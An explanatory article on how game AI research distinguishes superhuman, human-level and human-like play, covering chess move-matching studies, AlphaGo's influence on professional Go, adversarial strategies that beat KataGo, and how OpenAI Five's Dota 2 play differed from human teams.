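# Human-like and superhuman play in game AI: how they are told apart and how human-likeness is measured

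## What is the difference between superhuman, human-level and human-like play?

Game AI is the field of computer science that builds programs to play games. For most of its history, researchers judged these programs by whether they won, and programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the video game Dota 2. A smaller body of work asks whether a program plays as people do. That aim needs its own methods and measurements, and a program can be very good at winning without playing like any human.

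The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitive superhuman chess to 2005. In Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, experts expected computers to need at least another ten years to beat the best humans when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020).

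Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none, with a reduced choice of heroes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) count between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at an average step of the game, compared with about 35 legal moves in a chess position and 250 in Go.

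### How the programs choose their moves

An engine is a program that plays a board game, usually built to win. Most strong engines search before they move, examining their possible moves, the opponent's replies, their own answers to those, and so on. The possibilities soon become too numerous to follow to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and scores each position there by how promising it looks. It then works back from the scores to the best current move, assuming the opponent will also choose well. Deep Blue usually looked six to eight moves ahead and used a scoring rule with 8,000 terms, according to *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022).

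A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. If a chess program's policy gives a knight move 60 per cent in some position and a pawn move 30 per cent, the program will play the knight move about six of every ten times it reaches that position. People also have policies in this sense, because the definition depends only on how often a player chooses each action. This makes it possible to compare a person with a program.

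Modern programs usually hold their policy in a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, and training makes the choices that led to good results more probable. OpenAI Five learned this way, which requires no human games. In imitation learning, the program trains on records of human games and becomes more likely to do whatever the players did, good or bad. AlphaGo used both methods, learning first from 30 million examples of expert moves and then from self-play. The chess program Maia, built by McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues, learned only from games between people on the website Lichess, and it picks its moves without search.

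Strength needs a measure as well. An Elo rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from results. The gap between two ratings predicts the score when the players meet, with a win worth one point and a draw half. In its usual form, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, which matches the 76 per cent that ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reads off the official table. A player who does better than the prediction gains points, and one who does worse loses them. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale itself arbitrary, so a rating of 1500 means something only beside the ratings of other players in the same pool.

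### Two programs rated 1500

Superhuman play beats the best human players. Human-level play wins about as often as a given group of people, who may be grandmasters or beginners. Game results can show whether either term applies. Human-like play resembles the play of a stated group of people in its choices, errors and timing, and ratings don't measure that resemblance.

Two chess programs can reach the same rating of 1500, close to the Lichess average, in different ways. The first learns by imitating games between 1500-rated people. It overlooks the threats that such players overlook, and its mistakes tend to come in positions they find hard. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the objective of Maia-2, a successor to Maia, as matching human play at a given level, mistakes included. The second program is a powerful engine with a handicap. On most turns it plays the best move it can find, but occasionally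 it plays a random legal move. Its programmer raises the rate of random moves until its rating falls to 1500.

Against a 1500-rated opponent, each program should score half the points, so both are human-level for that group. But the second program plays twenty world-class moves and then gives away its queen in a position with no threats and nothing to calculate. No 1500-rated human plays like that. A rating is based on wins, draws and losses, so it doesn't reflect the pattern of good and bad moves behind each result.

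The second program is an extreme case, and real engines have milder handicaps. The most common is a limit on how many moves ahead the engine may look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this brings an engine closer to human choices, using fifteen versions of the chess engine Stockfish with different limits. The stronger versions predicted people's moves better than the weaker ones for players of almost every skill level, including fairly weak players. Chess players had already complained that weakened engines were easier to beat but seemed no more human, and this result gave quantitative support to that complaint.

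A program can be human-like only relative to a reference population, the group of people it is compared with. The first program above, for example, would imitate a grandmaster poorly. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) puts human diversity first among thirteen obstacles to human-like programs. It notes that a professional plays differently from an amateur, and that an elderly person often plays differently from a child who has just taken up video games.

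### Actions, impressions and thinking

Even with the population fixed, "human-like" can refer to a player's actions, the impression those actions make on a judge, or the thinking behind them. Much confusion in the field comes from switching between these meanings. Świechowski and Ślęzak quote one definition that requires a program's behavior to be indistinguishable from that of human players, and another that requires only "giving the feeling of being controlled by a (human) player". Whether a program meets the second definition can vary with the audience.

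In chess, the standard measure of how human-like a program's actions are is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the program picks the move the person played (*Chessformer*, 2026). But people also think longer over some moves than others and resign lost games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presented a program that also imitates these habits, and found no earlier engine to compare it with.

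Research on believability studies impressions, meaning what an audience accepts as human. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues distinguish believing that a character is a living being from believing that a person is controlling it. The second belief matters in game AI, and it hardly depends on graphics, but it does depend on the judge and the game. An experienced player generally spots a program more easily than a novice, so the same program can be believable to beginners and unbelievable to experts. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice is as good as any other, so a program that chooses at random gives a judge no evidence of whether it is human.

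The standard way to measure whether play seems human is a Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, whose first sketch of one used chess. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) reprints the passage. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B works by hand through a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing moves. C plays against either A or the paper machine from another room, seeing only the moves, and has to tell which it is. Turing expected C to find this quite difficult, and added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment.

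Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes the famous version of the test, which uses conversation. In the original game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. His sample dialogue already includes slowness and error as part of the imitation. The witness takes fifteen seconds to solve a chess problem and about thirty seconds to do an addition, which it gets wrong by a hundred.

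*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) restates the Turing test for video games. A person plays an interactive game with an unknown partner or opponent. If the person cannot tell from the play alone whether the other player is a human or a bot (a program that controls a character), the bot passes. In the contest Hingston built on this idea, a judge, a bot and a second person play together. The second person is only trying to win, whereas the woman in Turing's version tries to help the interrogator. The bot also receives information about its surroundings as data messages, while the people have to look and listen. Hingston took a pass to show that a bot could appear human and did not claim that it would be intelligent.

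Superficial behaviour can make a machine seem human. In a 1952 radio discussion that Łupkowski quotes, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", such as waiting before it answered or making spelling mistakes. Similarly, a chess engine that paused for a plausible time before each move might convince some judges that it was human, even if its moves stayed the same.

Thinking is harder to observe. Epstein points out that the 1955 proposal that launched AI research used the word "simulate" for what a machine would do with intelligence. Researchers could therefore match the output of human thought by any method, whereas "emulate" would have required them to copy how people solve problems. Rautureau's 2026 master's thesis, *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, bases its classification on a similar distinction, between behavioural alignment and cognitive plausibility. Behavioural alignment is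 the similarity between a program's observable play and human play, whether in single moves, sequences of moves, or statistics of whole games such as their length. The Turing test falls under behavioural alignment because the judge sees only behaviour. Cognitive plausibility is the degree to which the program's inner methods could resemble human thinking.

Psychology gives some idea of what would count as plausible. In a 1946 study that Rautureau draws on, chess players considered only three or four moves in a position and followed them five or six moves deep. The depth hardly differed between strong players and experts, but the experts were better at picking which moves to look at. On that evidence, a program that examines a dozen positions before moving is more plausible than one that examines millions. Plausibility is a matter of degree, though, and without a complete theory of the mind,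 people have to judge it case by case, which may be why most research has stayed with behaviour. Human-like moves also don't require a human-like method, since imitation learning can reproduce them without modelling the thinking behind them. Nor has anyone shown that human-like methods reliably lead to human-like moves.

Rautureau adds two further axes. One is modelling range, which is whether the program models a whole population, people who share a playing style, or a single person. A program that averages over a population may play like a crowd that votes on every move. If half the players attack and half defend, the majority choice can switch from one plan to the other and back within a few moves, and no individual plays that way. Rautureau counts Maia and Maia-2 as population-wide. That seems a little harsh, since the thesis elsewhere accepts similar skill as grounds for grouping players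 into a style, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes both programs as modelling populations divided by skill. Neither program was built to model a particular person.

The other axis is generalizability, the number of games a program can play in a human-like way without extensive rebuilding. Maia plays only chess, whereas people carry general ideas such as threats and planning from one board game to another, more easily between chess and its Japanese relative shogi than between chess and Go.

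### Why build human-like players

Teaching is the most obvious use of human-like play. The best move in a position may depend on a calculation that no learner could carry out, so telling the learner to play it does little good. Learners need advice they can follow with limited memory and time. A program that models players at a given level can also predict where they are likely to blunder, and a tutor could start with those positions.

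The commercial reason for building human-like AI is to give people suitable opponents. As chess engines grew stronger, people found them less fun and less instructive to play, and chess websites began to offer weaker ones. It is less certain whether human-likeness itself makes a game more enjoyable. Hingston cites experiments in which people found bots trained on human play more human-like and more fun than standard scripted bots, but Togelius and colleagues later saw no clear evidence that human-like characters make games more appealing. Comparing the two kinds of bot cannot settle the question, because they also differ in ways other than human-likeness.

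The case is stronger with teammates. Rautureau cites studies of collaborative tasks in which programs that modelled human behaviour did better than programs that treated their partners as optimal players. This makes sense, because a program that expects a perfect partner will plan around help that a human may not give.

Game designers want programs that can stand in for human testers, to estimate how long a game lasts or whether it is balanced. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that human-like programs are difficult to use for this because it may be unclear how people will play a game that is still in development.

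Researchers also use chess to study human decisions. Online chess sites record the position, the move and the time taken in hundreds of millions of games, by players from beginners to the world champion. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess as a test bed for the wider problem of building systems that work alongside people in fields such as medicine and law, where a machine that reaches its answers very differently from people may be hard to learn from or even dangerous to follow. Rautureau objects that a program which copies a player's moves may show what the player decided without showing how or why.

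## Why do the strongest chess and Go programs play unlike people?

The strongest engines play unlike people mainly because nothing in their training rewards playing like people. AlphaGo first learned to imitate experts, and its network came to predict 57 per cent of their moves, against a previous record of 44 per cent. Google's *AlphaGo* explains that the developers then turned to self-play because they wanted to beat the best players, not just mimic them. From then on, training favoured whatever moves won, whether or not an expert would have considered them.

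KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learns from self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A neural network takes a position and outputs a policy for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Using both, Monte Carlo tree search follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a "visit". When the visits run out, the program plays the move with the best search result. Training then adjusts the policy to match the search results and the win estimate to match who won, so the next search starts from better guesses.

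AlphaGo estimated only who would win, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. This led to choices that look odd to people, because a person who is ahead usually wants a bigger lead to protect against later mistakes.

Difficulty also affects an engine's choice of move less than a person's. Suppose a chess player is a rook ahead and can either trade off most of the remaining pieces or start an attack that wins only if the next nine moves are exact. Most people would trade, because they might go wrong in the attack. An engine that estimates a 99.5 per cent chance of winning with the attack and 99 per cent with the trade will attack. Its estimate is based on finding all nine moves, which it usually does. An engine can also drop a plan as soon as another scores slightly higher, whereas a person who has spent ten minutes on a plan tends to stick with it.

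The strongest programs search far more positions than a person could. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players, and they also ran it with ten million. But search explains only part of the difference. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo passes the best humans at about 64 visits. With no search, it plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Much of its unfamiliar judgement must therefore come from the network, which learned from millions of games that no person played.

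### How often engines choose the human move

To measure the difference in chess, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into nine groups by player rating, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They excluded the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per group.

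The researchers tested two chess engines, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish at that time scored positions with rules written by human experts, and the researchers limited how deep it could search. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. It learns from self-play, and the researchers used versions from different stages of its training. The table gives each version's highest move-matching accuracy and the group of players on which it reached it. Leela's ratings come from its own internal scale, so they are not comparable with the players' ratings.

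| Engine version | Highest match with people's moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, rated 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
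| Leela, rated 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Across all search depths and rating groups, Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent of people's moves. Even the version that looked only one move ahead, which plays weakly, matched the 1900-rated players best. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings, and the version rated 2700 matched about 40 per cent of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. Leela's lead of five percentage points over Stockfish gives some support to commentators who had called AlphaZero's style more human than that of older engines.

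Many positions offer several good moves, so a match of 41 per cent does not mean that the other 59 per cent of Stockfish's moves would look strange to a person. Engines also have no single inhuman style. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela agreed with each other in only 47 per cent of positions, about as often as Leela agreed with the 1900-rated players, who are good amateurs.

### Why a weaker engine is not a more human one

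A weakened engine can reach human-level results and still make inhuman mistakes. What goes wrong depends on how the programmer weakens it.

An engine with a depth limit searches equally far ahead everywhere on the board. If the limit is four moves, it finds almost every threat within that range but misses a trap that closes on the sixth. People are less consistent. A club player may follow a long series of forced captures correctly and then leave a knight where a pawn can take it. In the Stockfish test, versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 differed considerably in strength but matched people's moves almost equally well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg concluded that the way Stockfish gains and loses strength is largely unrelated to the way people do.

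Stopping the training early produces even less human-like play. A half-trained network is partway from random moves to world-class play, but human beginners learn differently. They know to recapture after losing a queen long before they know anything about strategy. The Leela version rated 1000 matched barely a quarter of the moves of 1100-rated players, the group it matched best.

A milder method than playing random moves keeps the engine's full search but has it occasionally play a lower-ranked move, such as its fifth choice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not test this method, but their work on blunders suggests why it fails. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more, and trained a network to predict from the position whether a person was about to make one. The network clearly outperformed simpler methods. If people blundered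 at random, the position would not help predict their blunders. An engine that picks its mistakes at random will go wrong in easy positions and play well in hard ones.

A more careful programmer could make an engine err more often in positions that people find hard, but the engine would need a model of which positions those are and which wrong moves tempt people there. Such a model can be learned from human games, which is why Maia's developers trained it on those games instead of weakening an engine.

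### Move 37

The most famous inhuman move in Go came in the second game of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than players normally went at that stage. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

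Just after the match, Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* attributes the calculation to AlphaGo itself, which is plausible because AlphaGo was first trained to predict expert moves. The figure is therefore a model's estimate. Nobody could have counted how often people chose the move, because hardly anyone would ever have faced that exact position.

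Google gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat. Since a person played that move, rarity alone can't show that a machine played a move. If 100 of the legal moves in a Go position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person will play one of them about once in every hundred turns. Most such moves will be poor. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both very unlikely and very good, and in 2016 people had trouble seeing that it was good.

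*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses move 37 as its leading example of machine knowledge that people lack. But people can learn from a game record. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, players of all levels have since studied the move, and professional Go has changed a good deal.

### How AlphaGo changed human play

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tracked that change through 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo choose a move in each position. They scored each human move as 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between its estimated chance of winning and that of KataGo's move. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the professional's gave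 52, the professional scored 97.

The quality of professional Go play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. For each game, Shin and colleagues also found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the record. These novel moves began to appear earlier in games. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which almost closed the gap.

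Memorising the programs' moves may account for some of the professionals' improvement, but it can't easily account for all of it. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and still found the improvement in the rest. It also appeared after move 20, when practically every game has reached a position new to both players, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

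*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence than timing alone that the programs caused the change. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. The same article cites a study in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

The measure of quality has a weakness, though, because it relies on KataGo's ratings. A player who learned to favour the moves KataGo rates highly would score higher even where those ratings were wrong. Removing the matching moves doesn't fully solve this, because KataGo also rated the remaining moves. On average, KataGo evaluates moves far better than any person does, so most of the measured improvement is probably real, but the data can't cleanly separate playing better from playing more like KataGo.

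Human Go players have come to play more like the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when 300 years of human games were replayed, a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, chose the same move as the human player increasingly often over time. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. A program can therefore become more human-like without changing, so a reference population for Go needs a date as well as a skill level. An opening that would have pointed to a machine in 2015 might point to a well-prepared professional in 2021.

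### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

By ordinary measures, the strongest Go programs are far better than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and says no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the usual Elo formula, a person rated 3,900 should score about one point in 1,600 games against it. KataGo is also superhuman by a large margin, but Wang and colleagues found a way to beat it almost every time.

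Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would reply, but it learned only from its own side of the games, so it was learning to beat KataGo rather than to play good Go. The first version won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early. These wins were close to a technicality, because the game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo lost any territory that still had a few stray enemy stones in it. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

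They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A person would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the threat just one move before the capture.

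The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits per move. A search that large takes over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware.

The same adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the next all the way round. They rank all players on a single scale of strength, and they predict results well only when players differ mainly in strength.

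People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically any opponent. Other players have repeated the attack against several strong programs. A person who understands the ring can adapt the idea to a new opponent, whereas the adversary, with no further training, won only 6.1 per cent of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

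### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

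Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. KataGo's network of May 2024 had trained on many more ring positions, but a new adversary beat it in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo could handle nearly every attack it had met, but a fresh adversary still won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

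Their last defence was to change the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, so it might misjudge a large ring. The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates this program just below superhuman strength, and it lost to the ring as well. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises against itself faces an opponent that shares its blind spot and never exploits it.

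In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that there are vastly many possible kinds of ring fight, and that an adversary has little incentive to find others once it has found one that works. This helps to explain why training on new examples keeps failing to fix the weakness, because each adversary reveals one variant and KataGo learns that variant without learning the general rule. Some weaknesses do not involve rings. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 91 per cent of games against a late-2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rules against repetition then stopped KataGo from taking one back.

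No test published since 2024 appears to have shown a defence that withstands the attack, or to have measured the attack against KataGo's 2026 networks. A different kind of human victory was well publicised in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's leading player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, valued that start at about 17 points. It also reported that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game plus extra time. According to the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, Shin avoided fights, played for territory and won the last game by 11.5 points.

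Shin, the world's best player, needed two extra stones to win a match by protecting his lead with conventional play. Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win with the ring. The match is therefore some evidence of how far KataGo is ahead in ordinary Go, but very little evidence of whether the blind spot remains.

### Differences that ordinary games hide

KataGo's code came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. The adversary has to play a good deal of bad Go to set up its ring, so opponents who were trying to play well had no reason to attempt it. KataGo's assessments of which groups were safe matched human judgement, or improved on it, in nearly all the positions that anyone had looked at, but the two could still rest on different rules.

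One objection is that the comparison is unfair to KataGo. Nobody can freeze a grandmaster and play millions of games against the copy, checking how it would reply before choosing each move. Such a search might well uncover absurd weaknesses in people too. Being frozen also made KataGo easier to beat repeatedly, since a person who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game.

But freezing can't explain why the defences failed, because KataGo learned from a great many examples and still lost when the ring was changed slightly. Tseng and colleagues report that people find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, and that novices can learn the defence from a simple explanation. This is good evidence that KataGo represents these positions differently from people, even if a similar search might also find weaknesses in a grandmaster.

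Move-matching accuracy would probably not reveal this difference, because it averages over positions from recorded games, where large rings under attack are rare. A program could therefore match people's moves very well and still fail in a way that no amateur would.

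## How did OpenAI's Dota 2 program play differently from human teams?

OpenAI Five's broad strategy resembled that of strong human teams, but it moved its heroes around the map more often, attacked more readily with injured heroes and spent its resources sooner. Some of this may reflect different judgement, as in Go. But Dota 2 runs in real time, and OpenAI Five received information and gave commands in ways that no person can, so part of its style may come from those advantages. They don't arise in Go, where both players see the same board and gain nothing by placing a stone quickly.

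### What the program received and controlled

Five identical copies of one neural network each controlled one of the team's five heroes. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the copies received nearly the same information. Each copy also received a signal identifying its hero.

A person plays from a screen that shows part of the map, and has to click on a unit to check some of its details. At each step, OpenAI Five instead received about 16,000 values all at once, giving the position, health and other properties of the units its team could see. Berner and colleagues chose this format because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They took care to include only information that a person could also obtain.

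The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the program chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. It selected the action and its target directly, without moving a mouse. Hand-written rules handled some other tasks, such as buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and steering the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

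The program trained for ten months by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the rest. The developers took only one thing from human games, statistics on which items each hero usually buys, and used them to vary purchases during training. Because a 45-minute game gives only one win or loss to learn from, they also rewarded things that human players generally consider good, such as collecting gold or damaging enemy buildings. Some of the program's resemblance to human teams may therefore come from these rewards.

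### Results against people

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, twice on 13 April 2019, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. An earlier version had lost both its games against professionals at the 2018 world championship. Irpan, an AI researcher who wrote about the match, noted that one ranking placed OG only about 11th by then, but thought this hardly mattered because the program had also beaten other professional teams.

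Two games show little about how a program handles unusual opponents, so OpenAI let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April. The program played 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 7,215 (99.4 per cent). People abandoned 3,140 of the games, some right after the teams had chosen their heroes, and Berner and colleagues counted every abandoned game as a win for the program. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0 per cent).

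Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins unevenly. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that one team won ten games in a row. Against a program that wins 99 per cent of its games, that is very unlikely to be luck, so the team had probably found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. After the April match, the OG player N0tail had predicted that OG would start winning very reliably if it could play 50 games.

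### How its style differed

The program's style changed a lot during training. Early versions preferred big group fights to gathering resources. They won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but had no way to recover if they fell behind. In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) noted that the program also gave a lot of early gold to support heroes, which human teams usually leave short of resources. Later versions concentrated resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when they were behind.

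Berner and colleagues list three differences that remained in the final version:

- Human teams tend to assign each hero to an area of the map and reassign it only occasionally. OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often.
- People are often cautious when their hero is low on health. The program seemed very good at judging when an attack by a weakened hero was worth the risk.
- People tend to save consumable items, and abilities that take a long time to recharge, in case a better opportunity comes. The program used them more readily.

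The second difference, that the program attacked with a weakened hero more often, is hard to attribute to either judgement or information. The program received exact health and damage figures for every visible unit at every step. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* adds that it could calculate the precise range of its attacks. A person with the same numbers, and time to use them, might do the same.

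Like human players, the program rated Sniper highly among the 17 heroes, but unlike them it gave a low value to Earthshaker. This was because it had trouble with the geometry of the barrier that Earthshaker's Fissure ability raises across the ground. The same weakness showed in an August 2018 match against five strong players, most of them former professionals. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a program-controlled hero that stood still when a Fissure blocked its path. The program also placed wards, which give a view of the surrounding area, in spots that weren't useful.

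The program's lack of hesitation struck the human team most. One player, Fogged, said that human teams approach a fight wondering whether they are stronger, while the program attacked at once. Another, Merlini, described an attack in the opening moments of a game, which is rare in normal play.

All this evidence consists of players' and developers' impressions. Berner and colleagues say the program's style is difficult to analyse rigorously, and they summarise players' comments only in general terms. The players also knew they were facing a machine, which could have affected what they noticed. Some of the claims would be easy to check. Game records show where each hero went, so someone could count how often heroes changed areas and compare the rate with that in professional matches. Without such a count, "much more frequently" could mean twice as often or ten times as often.

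### Reaction time

OpenAI reported an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds (ms) for the June 2018 version. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told The Register that the program received new information every four frames, so it saw each event zero to three frames late, or 1.5 on average. It could respond one frame later, for a total of 2.5 frames, or 82.5 ms at about 33 ms per frame.

Before the August match, OpenAI raised the program's reaction time to 200 ms. In the final version, the game ran for four frames while the network computed its next action. The program therefore took five to eight frames (167 to 267 ms) to respond to an event, with an average of 217 ms.

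Berner and colleagues compared this with about 250 ms for typical human visual reactions. That figure comes from controlled experiments, in which people usually know what signal to expect and how to respond. Berner and colleagues found no reliable data on Dota 2 professionals and thought 250 ms was probably too low for players during a game.

Even if average reaction times were equal, the program could do things that people can't. If an enemy starts a spell that takes 300 ms to cast, and a hero has an ability that interrupts it instantly, the program can interrupt the spell every time because its slowest response is 267 ms. A person who averages 250 ms will sometimes take more than 300 ms, and will nearly always be too late if they are looking at another part of the map when the spell begins. They also have to recognise the spell, choose a response and move the mouse to the target. The program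 received the relevant data wherever the event happened, and its reaction time did not vary with the state of the game.

This probably explains a complaint by the AI researcher Mike Cook, which Canaan and colleagues discuss. Cook noted that the program interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even with a 200 ms reaction time.

OpenAI Five also had an advantage in coordination. Human teammates have to tell each other what they are about to do, or guess. The five copies in OpenAI Five used the same policy, had nearly the same information and had practised together throughout training, so each could fit its actions to what the others were likely to do. The June 2018 version had no explicit channel for the copies to send each other messages. The final version pooled part of the processed information across all five, though most of it was already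 common to them.

The rewards also encouraged teamwork. During training, OpenAI based more and more of each hero's reward on the team's average, until the heroes shared all rewards equally. A hero then lost nothing by sacrificing itself for the team's benefit. The commentator Blitz, who played against the program, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

Players can misjudge what caused a play that seems inhuman. After the August match, a player called MoonMeander recalled being about to kill an enemy hero when its courier delivered a healing item at the perfect moment and the hero used it immediately. MoonMeander was sure that no human could have done that. But hand-written rules controlled the courier, so the network was responsible only for using the item, and the timing of the delivery may have been luck.

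OpenAI saw no evidence that increasing the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 ms changed how it played, and attributed its strength to teamwork rather than reflexes. That may well be right, but OpenAI gave no figures. A better test would change only the program's reaction time and measure how often it won.

### Limits on other programs

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which each player commands an army. It beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches while receiving information from the entire visible map at once. DeepMind then required it to move a camera to choose which region to observe, as people do, and this version lost a public match to MaNa. The wider view may have helped the earlier version, but one match isn't enough to tell, especially since MaNa had already played against AlphaStar.

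The main criticism of AlphaStar concerned its control of many units at once. StarCraft players measure dexterity in actions per minute because they command so many units, so a human-like reaction time wouldn't remove this advantage. Limiting average actions per minute might not either. A program could act very little in quiet periods and then direct every unit precisely during a short battle, while a person with the same average would waste some clicks and miss others.

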